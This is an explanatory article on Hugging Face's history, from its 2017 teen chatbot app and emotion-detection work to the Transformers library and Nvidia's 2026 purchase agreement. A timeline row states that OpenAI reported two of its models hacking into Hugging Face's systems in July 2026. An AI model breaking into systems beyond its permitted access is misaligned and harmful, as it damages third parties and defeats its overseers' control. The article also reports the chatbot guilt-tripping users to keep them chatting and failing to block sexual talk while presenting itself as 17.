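# Hugging Face: from a chatbot for teenagers to a $12.9 billion sale to Nvidia

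## What is Hugging Face?

Hugging Face is an American company that runs a website where people publish and download artificial intelligence models, datasets for training them, and small applications that use them. It also writes free software for running the models. Three French entrepreneurs, Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, founded it in New York in 2016 to make a chatbot for teenagers, and named it after the 🤗 emoji. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The sale has not closed. The US Justice Department is asking how it would affect competition, according to a Reuters report relayed in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). In early December Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia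 Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

Most of the models on the site come from other people. Hugging Face trains some of its own, including the SmolLM family of small language models, but its main business is distribution. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models that they built themselves and keep on servers they control, so calling them Hugging Face's "rivals", as Taha (2026) does in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, can blur the difference.

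### The basic terms, with a garden centre

Suppose a garden centre gets two hundred emails a day, and the owner wants a program that sorts them into orders, complaints and questions about plants. A programmer could write rules by hand, such as "if the email contains the word *refund*, file it under complaints". But customers also write complaints like "third time this month, honestly", which rules like this would miss.

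A **model** replaces the handwritten rules with arithmetic. The program turns the words of an email into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through a series of steps, and ends with three scores, one per folder. The email goes wherever the score is highest. The numbers that the program multiplies by are the model's **weights** (engineers also call them parameters). In the simplest version every word has one weight for each folder, and the complaint score is a plain sum:

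score(complaint) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is how many times the dictionary's first word appears in the email, w₁ is that word's weight for complaints, and so on. If "refund" has a weight of 2.1 and "thanks" has a weight of −0.8, an email that contains each word once, and no other words with nonzero weights, scores 1.3.

These values come from training. The computer starts with random weights, works through emails that a person has already sorted, and after each batch shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the scores less wrong. A modern language model has millions or billions of weights in many layers, with further operations between the layers, so word order and context can affect the result, unlike in the simple sum. The model is still a file of weights and some code that does the arithmetic, and anyone who has both can run it.

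Two hundred emails a day are far too few to train a language model from scratch. The garden centre would therefore start from a **pretrained model**, which somebody else has trained on a huge general collection of text. Its weights already reflect a good deal about how English works, including that "third time this month" usually signals a problem. The owner then sorts perhaps a thousand old emails by hand, and the programmer trains the model a little further on those, which is called **fine-tuning**. The procedure is the same as before, but it starts from the pretrained weights and needs much less data. It produces a new set of weights, which the garden centre could also publish if the original licence allows it.

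The programmer can take the code for all this from an **open-source library**, a body of ready-made code that anyone may read, change and build into other software. With a good library, the sorting program takes a few dozen lines.

The programmer will edit those few dozen lines over time and sometimes make mistakes, so the code is kept in a **repository**, a folder that holds files and the full history of changes to them. The usual tool for this is a free program named Git. If Tuesday's edit sends every order to the complaints folder, the programmer can go back to Monday's version with one command. **GitHub**, which belongs to Microsoft, is a website where people store Git repositories online, read each other's code and propose corrections. Hugging Face's site does a similar job for models and datasets.

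Anyone may download the weights of an **open-weight model**, but its developer may keep the training data and training code private, and many do. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls. The customer sends text over the internet, gets a result back and usually pays by the amount of text. The garden centre could sort its post with a closed model, but it would have to send every customer's email to an outside company. Journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, keeps the terms apart in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), the blog post that announced the purchase, and promises continued support for "open source and open weight models".

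### Transformers and the Hub

Hugging Face has two main products, and people often use its name for either.

**Transformers** is an open-source library, code that programmers install and run on their own or rented computers to load, run and fine-tune pretrained models. It is named after the transformer, the type of neural network the company first wrote it for. "Transformers", with a capital letter and an "s", means the software.

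**The Hub** is the website and the storage behind it. Each model has its own repository, which holds the weights, some settings and usually a page of description. Datasets and applications have repositories too. Most of the applications are small demonstrations that visitors can try in a web browser without installing anything. Some models generate text, and Verdict also mentions models that turn speech into text and text into speech.

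In practice the two work together. When the garden centre's programmer runs the sorting program for the first time, roughly this happens:

1. The program passes Transformers the name of a model on the Hub.
2. Transformers downloads the files from that model's repository. They include the weights, a short settings file that lists such things as the number of layers, and the table for turning words into numbers.
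3. It saves a copy on the computer's disk, so that later runs need no download.
4. It picks out the code for that type of model, which is part of the library, builds the network according to the settings and fills in the weights.
5. Emails go in and scores come out, all on the garden centre's own machine. Hugging Face never receives the emails.

Transformers and the Hub can also be used separately. Transformers can load weights from a local folder, even if they were never on the Hub. Programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp can download compatible models from the Hub and run them with their own code instead of Transformers.

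Step 4 gives the library more influence than a download tool would normally have. A file of weights is useless without code that arranges them correctly, and a new kind of model needs new code. Until someone adds that code to Transformers, its users cannot load the model in the ordinary way. *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, calling the library "the gatekeeper for model releases." That description fits the default route but slightly overstates the library's control, since a developer can publish the necessary code next to the weights or use another program.

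### Size in September 2026

When Nvidia announced the agreement, Huang wrote that more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators used Hugging Face and shared more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. He also wrote that more than 200,000 companies used the platform. Most of the coverage gives the same figures, but this is not independent confirmation. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) attributes them to Hugging Face, and Nvidia probably got them from there too.

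The 200,000 companies are users, and downloading a public model is free, so the figure is not a count of paying customers. Forlini writes of "enterprise clients", which sounds like more than Huang claims in his post. Many of the 3 million models are fine-tuned versions of a much smaller number of pretrained models, as the garden centre's email sorter would be if the owner put it online. Others are copies converted to another file format.

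Most people come to the Hub to download what others have published. Even if each of the 3 million models came from a different user, about 15 million of the 18 million users would have published no models.

Hugging Face is a small company, but estimates of its staff differ. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Hugging Face have?* gives a figure of about 393 for June 2026. Contrary Research's *Hugging Face*, a company profile last updated in January 2026, lists 655. There would be about 46,000 users per employee at the lower figure and 27,000 at the higher.

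### Why a chip maker cares about open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model needs hardware to run it, and models with more weights need more memory. Hugging Face's smallest SmolLM model has 135 million weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up 270 megabytes, which any recent laptop can handle. BLOOM, a language model that came out of a research workshop Hugging Face launched with other groups in 2021, has 176 billion weights, which take up 352 gigabytes in the same format. Running it would take at least five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size in data centres of the early 2020s. Storing the weights less precisely saves space but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

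Running a language model also takes a lot of arithmetic. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token a model like BLOOM does about one multiplication and one addition per weight. That comes to about 352 billion operations per token, or 176 trillion for an answer of 500 tokens. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic, but all the weights still have to be in memory or somewhere quickly accessible. An ordinary processor would be very slow at this. Nvidia's main product, the graphics processing unit or GPU, began as a chip for drawing video games, and it suits the job because it does thousands of these calculations at once.

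Closed models also need enormous numbers of GPUs, but they run in data centres fitted out by their developers or large cloud companies, so a few very big customers decide which chips to buy. Forlini points out that several of these customers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, are developing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. Buyers of chips for open-weight models are more scattered. A hospital, bank or university that downloads a model has to buy or rent the machines to run it, and hardly any of them will ever design a chip. Forlini writes that Nvidia sees open-weight models as "a core future revenue stream".

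Huang said that open models already drive half of Nvidia's business, according to Huxiu's *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. The figure depends heavily on what counts as "driving", and Huang was defending a purchase when he gave it, so it is better evidence of how Nvidia sees its market than of the market itself. The direction is still plausible. Taha reports that more companies are turning to open models because they tend to be cheaper than closed ones. Quality is also less of an obstacle than it was. Fortune (2026) noted in August that open models from Chinese laboratories, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, rivalled leading American systems on benchmarks.

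None of this requires anyone to buy from Nvidia. A small model can run on a laptop with no Nvidia parts, and cloud companies rent out machines with competing chips. In 2023 Hugging Face said that the next version of BLOOM would run on Amazon's Trainium chip. Huang has promised that the platform will not require Nvidia hardware after the sale. Nvidia still stands to gain whenever the use of open-weight models grows, as long as it keeps a large share of the hardware they run on.

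### Main dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Delangue, Chaumond and Wolf found Hugging Face in New York |
| March 2017 | TechCrunch reports on the company's chatbot app |
| December 2019 | Hugging Face raises $15 million to build its language-processing library |
| April 2021 | Hugging Face and other research groups launch the BigScience workshop |
| July 2022 | BigScience presents BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights |
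| August 2023 | Investors put in $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion |
| 2025 | Hugging Face reportedly turns down a $500 million investment from Nvidia |
| July 2026 | OpenAI says that two of its models hacked into Hugging Face's systems |
| 3 September 2026 | Nvidia announces the agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion |
| 28 October 2026 | Reuters reports that the US Justice Department is inquiring into the purchase |

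## What was the original chatbot, and how did it work?

The chatbot was a free iPhone app, also called Hugging Face. It gave each user an artificial friend to text with, and the two could trade jokes, gossip and selfies. The company tested it privately for six months with a few thousand people, mostly teenagers, and released it to everyone in March 2017.

### The founders

Clément Delangue, the chief executive, came from the business side of start-ups. As a boy in a small town in northern France, he sold imported quad bikes and motorbikes on eBay with his older brother, according to Eifling's *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, a profile for Sequoia, an investor in Hugging Face. As a student he built UniShared, a site where people could share what they learned in lectures. He turned down a job at Google and joined Moodstocks, a Paris start-up whose software recognised objects through a phone's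 camera. He had met its founders while working at eBay, which had bought a barcode scanner. He told the investor Elad Gil, in *Video and transcript*, that they said machine learning could recognise the object itself, and that he thought they were crazy. A later employer, Mention, brought him to New York, according to Internet History Podcast's *Clement Delangue of Hugging Face* (2025).

Julien Chaumond, the chief technology officer, is an engineer who studied at the École Polytechnique in France and at Stanford. He and Delangue met in 2011, according to *Hugging Face, the French start-up that became AI's warehouse*, a report by the news agency AFP published on TechCentral.ie. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, found a 2013 blog post in which Chaumond described meeting more than 30 candidates over 15 months for the role of "CEO-type" co-founder. If AFP's date is right, he already knew Delangue,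 his eventual co-founder, when he wrote the post.

Thomas Wolf, the chief science officer, knew Chaumond from engineering school. They played in a rock band that covered Alanis Morissette songs, Chaumond recalls in Sifted's *Fundraising in the US, Alanis Morissette covers and an emerging founders factory* (2024). Wolf earned a physics doctorate on superconducting materials, then spent five years as a patent attorney. According to his conference biography, AMLD's *Thomas Wolf*, he consulted for AI start-ups in 2015 and noticed that much of their mathematics was statistical physics under new names. He began teaching himself machine learning from books and online courses.

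One of those courses brought the three together. In a post that Turing Post quotes, Richard Socher remembers Delangue and his colleagues taking his Stanford class on language processing remotely from New York in 2015. Eifling writes that they gathered a study group of about three dozen people, including Wolf, and that by the end Delangue and Chaumond had invited Wolf to work with them. Socher later invested in the company.

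Texts from the app's early years do not describe Wolf as a founder. Delangue (2017) wrote about the app in *Becoming friend with an artificial intelligence*, an article for the alumni magazine of Télécom Paris, another engineering school. The note under the article names only him and Chaumond as the company's creators. Justin Caffier named the same two in his 2017 review of the app for Vice. In a 2018 interview with AlleyWatch, a New York start-up site, Delangue still spoke of "my cofounder Julien and I". By 2023 he was telling Gil about three co-founders.

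Wolf's biography helps reconcile these accounts. About a year after he started studying machine learning, a friend asked him to join "his startup" and build a science team. So he must have joined in 2016, or early 2017 at the latest, after the other two had begun the project. He was there for nearly all of the chatbot's life, but he seems to have been publicly described as a founder only later.

The company's first funding came from Betaworks, a New York investment firm, which put in $200,000 and gave the team a place in Botcamp, its accelerator (a short programme of funding and advice) for chatbot start-ups. Chaumond told Sifted that no French investor would have backed a virtual friend for teenagers with "no monetisation". He recalled that the Americans thought the idea was "completely half-baked but fun" and invested. By the public launch, the company had raised $1.2 million and had five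 employees.

### Fun instead of useful

The founders named the company after an emoji because emojis were popular, according to Internet History Podcast. The emoji, a smiling face with open hands, also suited a product that was supposed to feel affectionate.

In 2016 the best-known conversational programs were Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, which set timers, played music and read out the weather. Delangue later told Eifling that he had found them "extremely boring." In his launch post on Product Hunt, he wrote that his own chatbot's goal was "not to be useful or accurate but to be fun and emotional." He told VentureBeat that everyone would one day have an AI friend and talk to it daily.

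Delangue drew on three earlier products. SmarterChild was a chatbot that people talked to on instant messaging services in the early 2000s. The Tamagotchi, a Japanese toy of the 1990s, was an egg-shaped gadget with a digital pet that died if its owner neglected it. Children grew attached to it even though its behaviour was extremely simple. Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, showed that a program built for small talk could reach a mass audience. Delangue put its monthly users at more than 50 million. He wrote on Product Hunt that everyone who used Xiaoice talked to the same character, and he thought he could improve on it by giving each Hugging Face user their own AI.

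Delangue's favourite comparison was with pets. People love dogs even though dogs are not very clever by human standards, so they might love an AI that isn't very clever either. The comparison is imperfect because a dog has feelings about its owner and the app had none, but this doesn't affect Delangue's prediction, which was only about whether people would get attached.

### How the app held a conversation

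Delangue's article of December 2017 describes how the team built the system up in stages, mostly by watching what users did.

The first version learned from film subtitles, the closest thing to recorded conversation the team could find. A common method at the time was to train a model to produce each subtitle line as a reply to the line before it. A program trained this way learns a lot about the rhythm of casual speech. It also picks up bad habits, because film characters talk about what is happening on screen and subtitles often don't show who is speaking.

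That version replied instantly, which made most people uncomfortable, so the developers added a delay. When users wanted to send pictures of their pets, the team let them send photos, and this soon became an exchange of selfies. The app used image recognition, which could usually tell a real selfie from a photo of something else. It replied with pictures such as a cartoon portrait of the character or the user's selfie with a silly filter.

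People also talked about their friends and hobbies, so the developers gave the app a memory. Delangue doesn't explain how it worked, but two journalists who tried the app in 2017 found clues. Rachel Metz of MIT Technology Review, whose article is reposted in gotcha!'s *It's embarrassing but true*, got a hint to type sentences in the form "My husband's name is __". When she wrote that she hated something, the app replied that it had added it to a list. When Caffier introduced himself, the app called him "undefined", the word JavaScript, a common programming language, prints for a value that hasn't been stored. Later he wrote that he was feeling depressed, and the app replied that it would remember he was "feeling hi I am feeling depressed today".

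These slips suggest a system of templates with blanks. Such a program looks for a pattern such as "I am feeling ___", saves the words that fill the blank and inserts them into a ready-made reply. When the pattern fails to match properly, it inserts the user's whole message instead. Caffier came to suspect he was talking to a "script bot" that followed a prepared tree of dialogue.

He was probably about half right. In March 2019, Delangue described a later version of the system on *Social AI with Hugging Face*, an episode of the podcast Practical AI. The servers ran many models in parallel for every incoming message, even though most of the results would go unused, and the difficult part was choosing between them. Some of the models formed a traditional chain, in which one worked out what the user wanted, another tracked the state of the conversation, and a third wrote the reply. Others were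 "end-to-end" models, which generated a reply directly from the message.

A question like "What's the weather?" went to a simple model that recognised the request and triggered a canned answer, usually a cheeky remark about how boring the weather was. An end-to-end model handled long, ambiguous conversations. If one model took too long, the system fell back on a faster one, and a reply within about a second was good enough. Delangue said that when the company started, he and his colleagues had expected to depend on these hybrids for a long time. By 2019 they were using mostly transformer networks.

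### DeepMoji, the emotion detector

Delangue writes that, "with the help of the MIT", the team later added a neural network trained on 1.2 billion tweets with emojis to recognise emotions in text. He doesn't name the network, but his description matches DeepMoji, which researchers at MIT and two Danish universities published in August 2017. Hugging Face also released an open-source version called torchMoji. Given the dates, the app probably launched without DeepMoji, although VentureBeat reported in March that the app already analysed users' tone and choice of words in some way.

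Emotion is hard to teach a computer because people have to label each example sentence as angry, sad or joyful, which is slow, and they disagree. Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017), in *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment*, used emoji as labels instead. Somebody who tweets "missed the last train 😭" has unintentionally labelled the sentence with a feeling. The researchers removed the emoji and trained a model to predict it from the words. To do this well, the model has to learn a lot about how people express emotion.

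Sources give two sizes for the training set, 1.2 billion and 1.6 billion, and both are correct. Felbo and colleagues started with 56.6 billion tweets from January 2013 to June 2017. They kept only English tweets that had no web links and contained at least one of 64 common emojis, which left about 1.2 billion (1,246 million). Many tweets had several different emojis, so they made one training example for each. "Missed the last train 😭😡" became two examples, one with each emoji as the answer, while a row of five 😭 counted once. This produced 1.6 billion examples. Delangue and *What can we learn from emojis?*, MIT Media Lab's post introducing the work, both give the 1.2 billion figure, which counts distinct tweets.

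The model first turns each word into a list of 256 numbers. Two layers of a network called an LSTM then read the text forwards and backwards, so that the numbers for each word also reflect its neighbours. This is how "great" can mean something different in "great party" and "great, late again". Next, the model decides how much each word should count:

eₜ = hₜ · w

aₜ = exp(eₜ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ)]

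v = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here hₜ is the list of numbers for the word in position t, and w is a set of weights that the model learns in training. Multiplying them gives the word a score, eₜ. The second line turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the third uses those shares to mix the words' lists into one, v. Suppose the three words of "great, late again" score 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so "great" gets a share of 0.67, "late" 0.24 and "again" 0.09. A last layer converts v into a probability for each of the 64 emojis.

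DeepMoji's first guess was the right emoji for 17.0% of test tweets, and its top five guesses included the right one for 43.8%. Random guessing would score 1.6% and 7.8%, and a simpler program that ignored most of the context scored 12.8% and 36.2%. DeepMoji's scores are low partly because, for many tweets, several emojis would do equally well.

After training the model to guess emojis, Felbo and colleagues fine-tuned it on eight small collections of text that people had labelled for sentiment, emotion or sarcasm, and it beat the best earlier method on all of them. On YouTube comments, with only 1,000 labelled examples to learn from, it told positive from negative 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the same network without the emoji training. The variety of emojis also mattered. A version trained only to tell happy emojis from unhappy ones did almost as well on positive and negative comments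 but much worse on descriptions of emotional experiences, where it had to separate feelings such as fear and anger. An app needs to make such distinctions to react differently to a sad teenager and an annoyed one.

To compare DeepMoji with people, the researchers also had at least ten Americans rate each of several thousand tweets, then checked how often one randomly chosen rater agreed with the average of the others on whether a tweet was positive or negative. The single rater agreed 76.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for DeepMoji. The test left out neutral tweets and scored agreement with the average opinion, which a single person will often miss, so it doesn't show that DeepMoji was better than humans at reading emotion. Nobody has published a test of how well it worked on the messages that teenagers sent to Hugging Face.

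Detecting a feeling also doesn't guarantee a good response to it. In a press release, Hugging Face (2018) promised that the bot would know "how you are feeling" from a selfie or an emoji and start a suitable conversation. By then the system had separate models for sentiment, emotion, sarcasm and images, according to NVIDIA's *Cheeky AI Chatbot Wants to be your BFF*. Nvidia was interested in the start-up at that point because the company trained these models on Nvidia chips.

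### How many people used it

All the usage figures come from the company, and no outside party seems to have checked them.

| Date | What Hugging Face reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Private beta, up to March 2017 | About 50 interactions a day, mostly with people aged 13 to 20 | VentureBeat |
| Same period | More than 1 million messages in total; over 30% of users expressed an emotional connection | Delangue |
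| December 2017 | More than 20 million messages | Delangue |
| First half of 2018 | More than 100 million messages, about 1 million a day | NVIDIA |
| July 2018 | More than 200 million messages, over 1 million a day | Hugging Face |
| March 2019 | Half a billion messages | Practical AI |

The totals are roughly consistent. Going from 20 million messages in December 2017 to 200 million the following July takes an average of about 870,000 a day, close to the daily figure the company gave. The total in the note under Delangue's December article is 15 million, probably because somebody wrote the note earlier. Part of the growth came from new places to chat. The app was on the messaging services Kik and Facebook Messenger by 2018, and in February 2019 it began calling users on FaceTime.

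The figure of 50 interactions a day probably describes active users on the days they opened the app. If 3,000 testers had each exchanged 50 messages a day for six months, the total would have been about 27 million, but Delangue reported only "more than a million". The daily figure also gives little indication of how many people gave up after a day or two. The company published message counts far more readily than user counts, so a small group of very heavy users could account for much of the total.

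The claim about attachment rests on phrases like "I love you" and "you are my bff", which over 30% of testers typed at least once. Such messages were rare. Delangue counted 100,000 "declarations of love" among the first 100 million messages, or one in a thousand, according to Orange Cyberdefense's *Data I love you*. Some were surely jokes or attempts to see what the bot would do, but others were probably sincere. Delangue's article opens with a 16-year-old girl who wrote "I miss you!" to her AI. Metz, an adult who had expected to find the app silly, was embarrassed to be growing fond of it after three weeks. She liked that it asked follow-up questions about her baby daughter.

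The last figure from the time is half a billion messages, and later accounts have inflated it. Eifling writes of more than a billion, and Delangue told Gil "a couple of billion". At the average pace between July 2018 and March 2019, about 1.2 million a day, the app would have needed until the spring of 2020 to reach one billion. A billion isn't impossible, since Delangue spoke in March 2019 of "millions more" every day, but the company was changing direction by then.

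### Why better answers did not bring people back

During the private beta, the developers tried to make the bot smarter, assuming that people would stay longer with a program that answered questions correctly. Delangue told VentureBeat that they had been wrong, and that more accurate answers did not increase user retention, the share of users who keep coming back. For entertaining bots, he said, "retention rates are not correlated with how accurate the answers are."

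The company worked on making the bot entertaining. When a user asked for a fact, the bot might suggest googling it. It sent GIFs, told fortunes and wrote more to people who wrote more. In 2019, Delangue said on the Practical AI podcast that the company measured success by whether people liked the conversation, how many messages they exchanged and whether they came back.

His finding is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Hugging Face published no experiment, retention rates or definition of accuracy. With a few thousand testers and the technology of 2016, the "smarter" version may have improved too little to affect retention, even if accuracy did matter. People who had signed up for a silly chatbot were also the least likely to care whether it got its facts right.

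"Accuracy" may also cover both getting facts right and responding to what the user said. Caffier complained mostly about the second. The bot dodged his questions about religion, pretended to take a phone call when he asked about politics, and sent him the same picture three days in a row. Metz warmed to it when it seemed to listen. Their experiences suggest that wrong facts were much easier to forgive in a companion than irrelevant replies.

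The app used pressure as well as jokes to keep users. After Caffier's first day, it warned him that his bot's score was too low and that the administrators would have to "terminate" her. He went straight back to the chat. The Tamagotchi, a virtual pet that dies if neglected, used the same tactic, but this character could talk. Delangue also wrote that users would get "mad, nervous and impatient" when the AI stopped answering. He offered this as proof of friendship, though a worried parent could read it as a description of dependence.

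### Selfies and privacy

Criticism began within weeks of the launch. A reporter for Vice opened the app and found that it would not continue without a selfie. The reporter tried refusing, asking why it wanted one, and asking about the privacy policy, but each time the app replied, "It's not a pic fool. Take a pic from the keyboard!" It finally accepted a photo of the 1990s television star Luke Perry, then asked for the reporter's name and age. The article was headlined "Don't Send Your Selfies To This Creepy Chatbot for Teens", and O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) had shared it by 27 March.

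A user on Product Hunt described the same loop as the reporter. He tried to escape it by covering the lens with his hand, but the app told him that the picture was too brown.

Vice's reporter also read the privacy policy. It allowed the company to use personal information to choose content and "product offerings" for users, and to share non-identifying information with third parties for marketing and advertising. Personal information was to stay confidential. The reporter conceded that these terms were much like those of other online services, but objected that this one required its largely underage users to provide a photograph of their face before they could see the policy. Most services let people see the policy before they hand over anything sensitive.

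Delangue told Vice that the team had added the feature because users wanted it. "Selfies, for teenagers, are the main way of communicating emotions," he said. On Product Hunt he was blunter, saying that people who disliked selfies wouldn't like the current version of the app, though a later one might suit them better. These replies explain why the app offered selfies, but not why it wouldn't accept a refusal, which was the actual complaint and looks easy to fix with a "skip" button.

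Another Product Hunt user feared that depressed or awkward teenagers would talk to the app instead of to people. Delangue answered that it worked as a "trainer" for social life, because it asked things like "did you see some friends today". He said the company's experience pointed to more socialising rather than isolation, but he gave no data, and an app can't easily observe what its users do offline. As a precaution, the word "suicide" triggered a referral to Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service, according to Orange Cyberdefense.

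A more serious problem, which got less attention, was the failure of basic safeguards in an app aimed at teenagers. The bot told both Metz and Caffier that it was 17, and Caffier, who was 30, reported that it went along when he turned the conversation sexual. He treated the episode as a joke in his review. The failure came from the bot's tendency to follow the user's lead, which was also what made it fun.

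### Income and closure

There is no sign that the chatbot ever made money. The app was free, and at the launch VentureBeat reported that the company had no plans to sell products or services through it. Delangue told Metz that he was focusing first on building the AI. The privacy policy allowed advertising, but that doesn't show that the company earned anything from it. Investors funded the company. After it raised a further $4 million in 2018, Delangue told Madison Alworth of Cheddar, a business news channel, that it could develop its technology for the next few years without worrying about income.

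It is unclear when the chatbot shut down. In March 2019 it was still running on the iPhone and Messenger, and Delangue was still presenting it as the company's product. He later told Gil that the team had pursued the idea for "almost three years", and Sifted dates the change of direction to 2019. Both accounts describe when the company changed focus, and the app may have stayed online after that.

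## How did a chatbot company become a maker of open-source libraries?

Hugging Face changed its business gradually between November 2018 and the end of 2019. It had been giving away pieces of its chatbot's software since 2017. Then Thomas Wolf rewrote a new Google language model so that more researchers could use it, and developers' enthusiasm surprised the company. That code grew into the Transformers library, while the chatbot kept running alongside it for most of a year.

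### The first free components

A chatbot has to work out who or what its users are talking about. If somebody writes "My sister got a dog. She hates it", the program should connect "she" with the sister and "it" with the dog. Otherwise it may later ask why the dog hates her. Linguists call this task coreference resolution. A program that does this typically lists the people and things mentioned so far, scores how well each one fits the pronoun, and picks the one with the highest score.

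Hugging Face released its own program of this kind, NeuralCoref, in 2017. The developer wrote in *Neuralcoref*, a forum post about a version with a training guide, that the company used the program "in production" and was sharing it so others could train it on more languages.

The same year, the company released torchMoji, its copy of MIT's DeepMoji network, which detects emotions in text. Programmers build neural networks with a framework, a toolkit that supplies the basic arithmetic and calculates how to adjust the weights in training. The MIT researchers had used Keras. Hugging Face rewrote the network in PyTorch, Facebook's framework, and loaded MIT's trained weights into the new code. In the announcement, *PyTorch implementation of an emotion/sentiment/sarcasm detection model*, the developer called moving the weights "very simple". Rebuilding the network took more care because DeepMoji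 used a non-standard LSTM layer that the developer had to recreate by hand.

Together, the two programs could guess emotions and resolve pronouns, but they did not make up a chatbot. The company kept the jokes, the dialogue and the system for choosing between replies. The model in torchMoji came from someone outside the company.

### A chatbot competition

In 2018 OpenAI published GPT, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, together with its weights. Hugging Face rewrote GPT in PyTorch too, and used that version to enter ConvAI2, a competition for programs that make small talk. *TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019) describes the entry. All three founders are among its four authors.

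The organisers supplied conversations between pairs of paid strangers. Each person received a persona of about five sentences, such as "I am an artist" and "I recently got a cat", and had to play that character while getting to know the other. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports 17,878 training conversations and 1,015 test conversations that the organisers hid from competitors.

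That is too little text to learn English from. Wolf and his co-authors therefore started from the weights that OpenAI had trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books, about 800 million words. Books contain long continuous passages, so the model had already practised connecting a sentence with others well before it. The team then fine-tuned it for conversation:

1. The program joined the persona, the last three to five messages and a possible reply into one sequence of tokens.
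2. It turned each token into a list of 768 numbers by adding three lists together. One stood for the word, one for its position, and one for where it came from: the persona, the first speaker or the second. GPT had already learned the lists for words and positions. Persona sentences all shared the same positions, so that their order would matter less.
3. The model practised predicting each next word of the real reply. It also practised picking that reply out of a line-up with two to six random ones.
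4. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the errors on both tasks together, with the word errors counting double:

total error = 2 × word error + line-up error

Fine-tuning took about ten hours on four GPUs. To write a reply, the finished program built several candidates word by word, blocked phrases copied from the persona, and ranked the candidates by how probable they were and how well they would do in the line-up.

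| Measure | Hugging Face | Best other team | Organisers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 16.28 | 29.01 | 29.8 |
| Right reply out of 20 | 80.7% | 65.9% | 55.2% |
| Word overlap with the real reply (F1) | 19.5 | 18.39 | 16.18 |

Perplexity measures how much the real replies surprise the model. If it gives the m words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₘ, then

perplexity = exp(−[log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ] / m)

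A perplexity score of 16.28 means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely words. In the second test, random guessing would succeed 5% of the time. Wolf and his co-authors call their improvements of 45%, 46% and 20% "absolute", but these are relative to the baselines. Perplexity, for example, fell by 13.5 points from 29.8, a 45% drop.

The word-overlap score deserves little weight, because Dinan and colleagues found that a program could beat every competitor on it by always replying "i am you to do and your is like".

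Hugging Face won the automatic round against 22 other teams but came second in the human evaluation. Paid workers chatted briefly with each finalist and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4, with 100 ratings per program. The team Lost in Conversation took the main prize with a score of 3.11. Hugging Face scored 2.68, and real people scored 3.48.

To find out why, the organisers reread a sample of the conversations without knowing which program was which. They agreed with the workers and thought Hugging Face's bot asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it began a reply with a word like "what" or "why" 107 times, compared with 12 times for humans. Dinan and colleagues only tentatively blame this habit for the lower rating, but the result fits Delangue's earlier comment about his app that better answers don't necessarily make a chatbot more enjoyable.

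Both leading programs used transformers, and Lost in Conversation, like Hugging Face's program, had built on GPT. With brief fine-tuning, a general model that OpenAI had trained on books beat programs designed specifically for conversation. Any chatbot company could start from the same model, so Hugging Face's years of work on dialogue gave it less of an advantage than before.

The organisers' summary says that Hugging Face pretrained its model on two other collections of text, including one made of shuffled sentences. But the team's paper, which gives the same scores, argues against using shuffled sentences. The team is more likely to be right about its own model, and Wolf's later recollection supports its account. He told Sharma, in *The Past, Present and Future of Hugging Face with Thomas Wolf*, that the library's history began with the GPT adaptation and "winning a NLP competition".

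### The weekend port of BERT

The event that changed the company happened between 30 September 2018, when entries for ConvAI2 closed, and 9 December, when the organisers announced the winner.

*Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) announced on Friday 2 November that Google had released the code and weights of its new language model. Google hid 15% of the words in a large collection of text and trained BERT to guess them from the words on both sides, as in "the man went to the ___. he bought a ___ of milk." GPT uses only the words that come before. BERT set new records on 11 language tasks. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about Wikipedia passages, it scored 93.2, compared with 91.2 for people.

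Training BERT from scratch took four days on 4 to 16 of Google's specialised AI machines. Fine-tuning the finished model took a few hours on a single GPU, so many research groups could afford it. But Google had written the code for its own framework, TensorFlow, so the many researchers who used PyTorch had to switch frameworks or rewrite the model.

Delangue told Gil that Wolf announced one Friday night he would spend the weekend moving BERT to PyTorch. His colleagues told him to have fun. On Monday Wolf put the code on GitHub and posted a tweet about it that got about 1,000 likes. Delangue remembered the team wondering why so many people liked something so technical from a few unknown French developers.

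The dates fit his story. Google's documentation for the code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), includes a notice from Monday 5 November that "NLP researchers from HuggingFace" had made a PyTorch version able to reproduce Google's results. The plural suggests that Wolf had help. He could also have prepared, since Google had described BERT in a paper the month before. In the same notice, Google thanked another volunteer, Sosuke Kobayashi, for a version in a different framework, Chainer.

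### What the port involved

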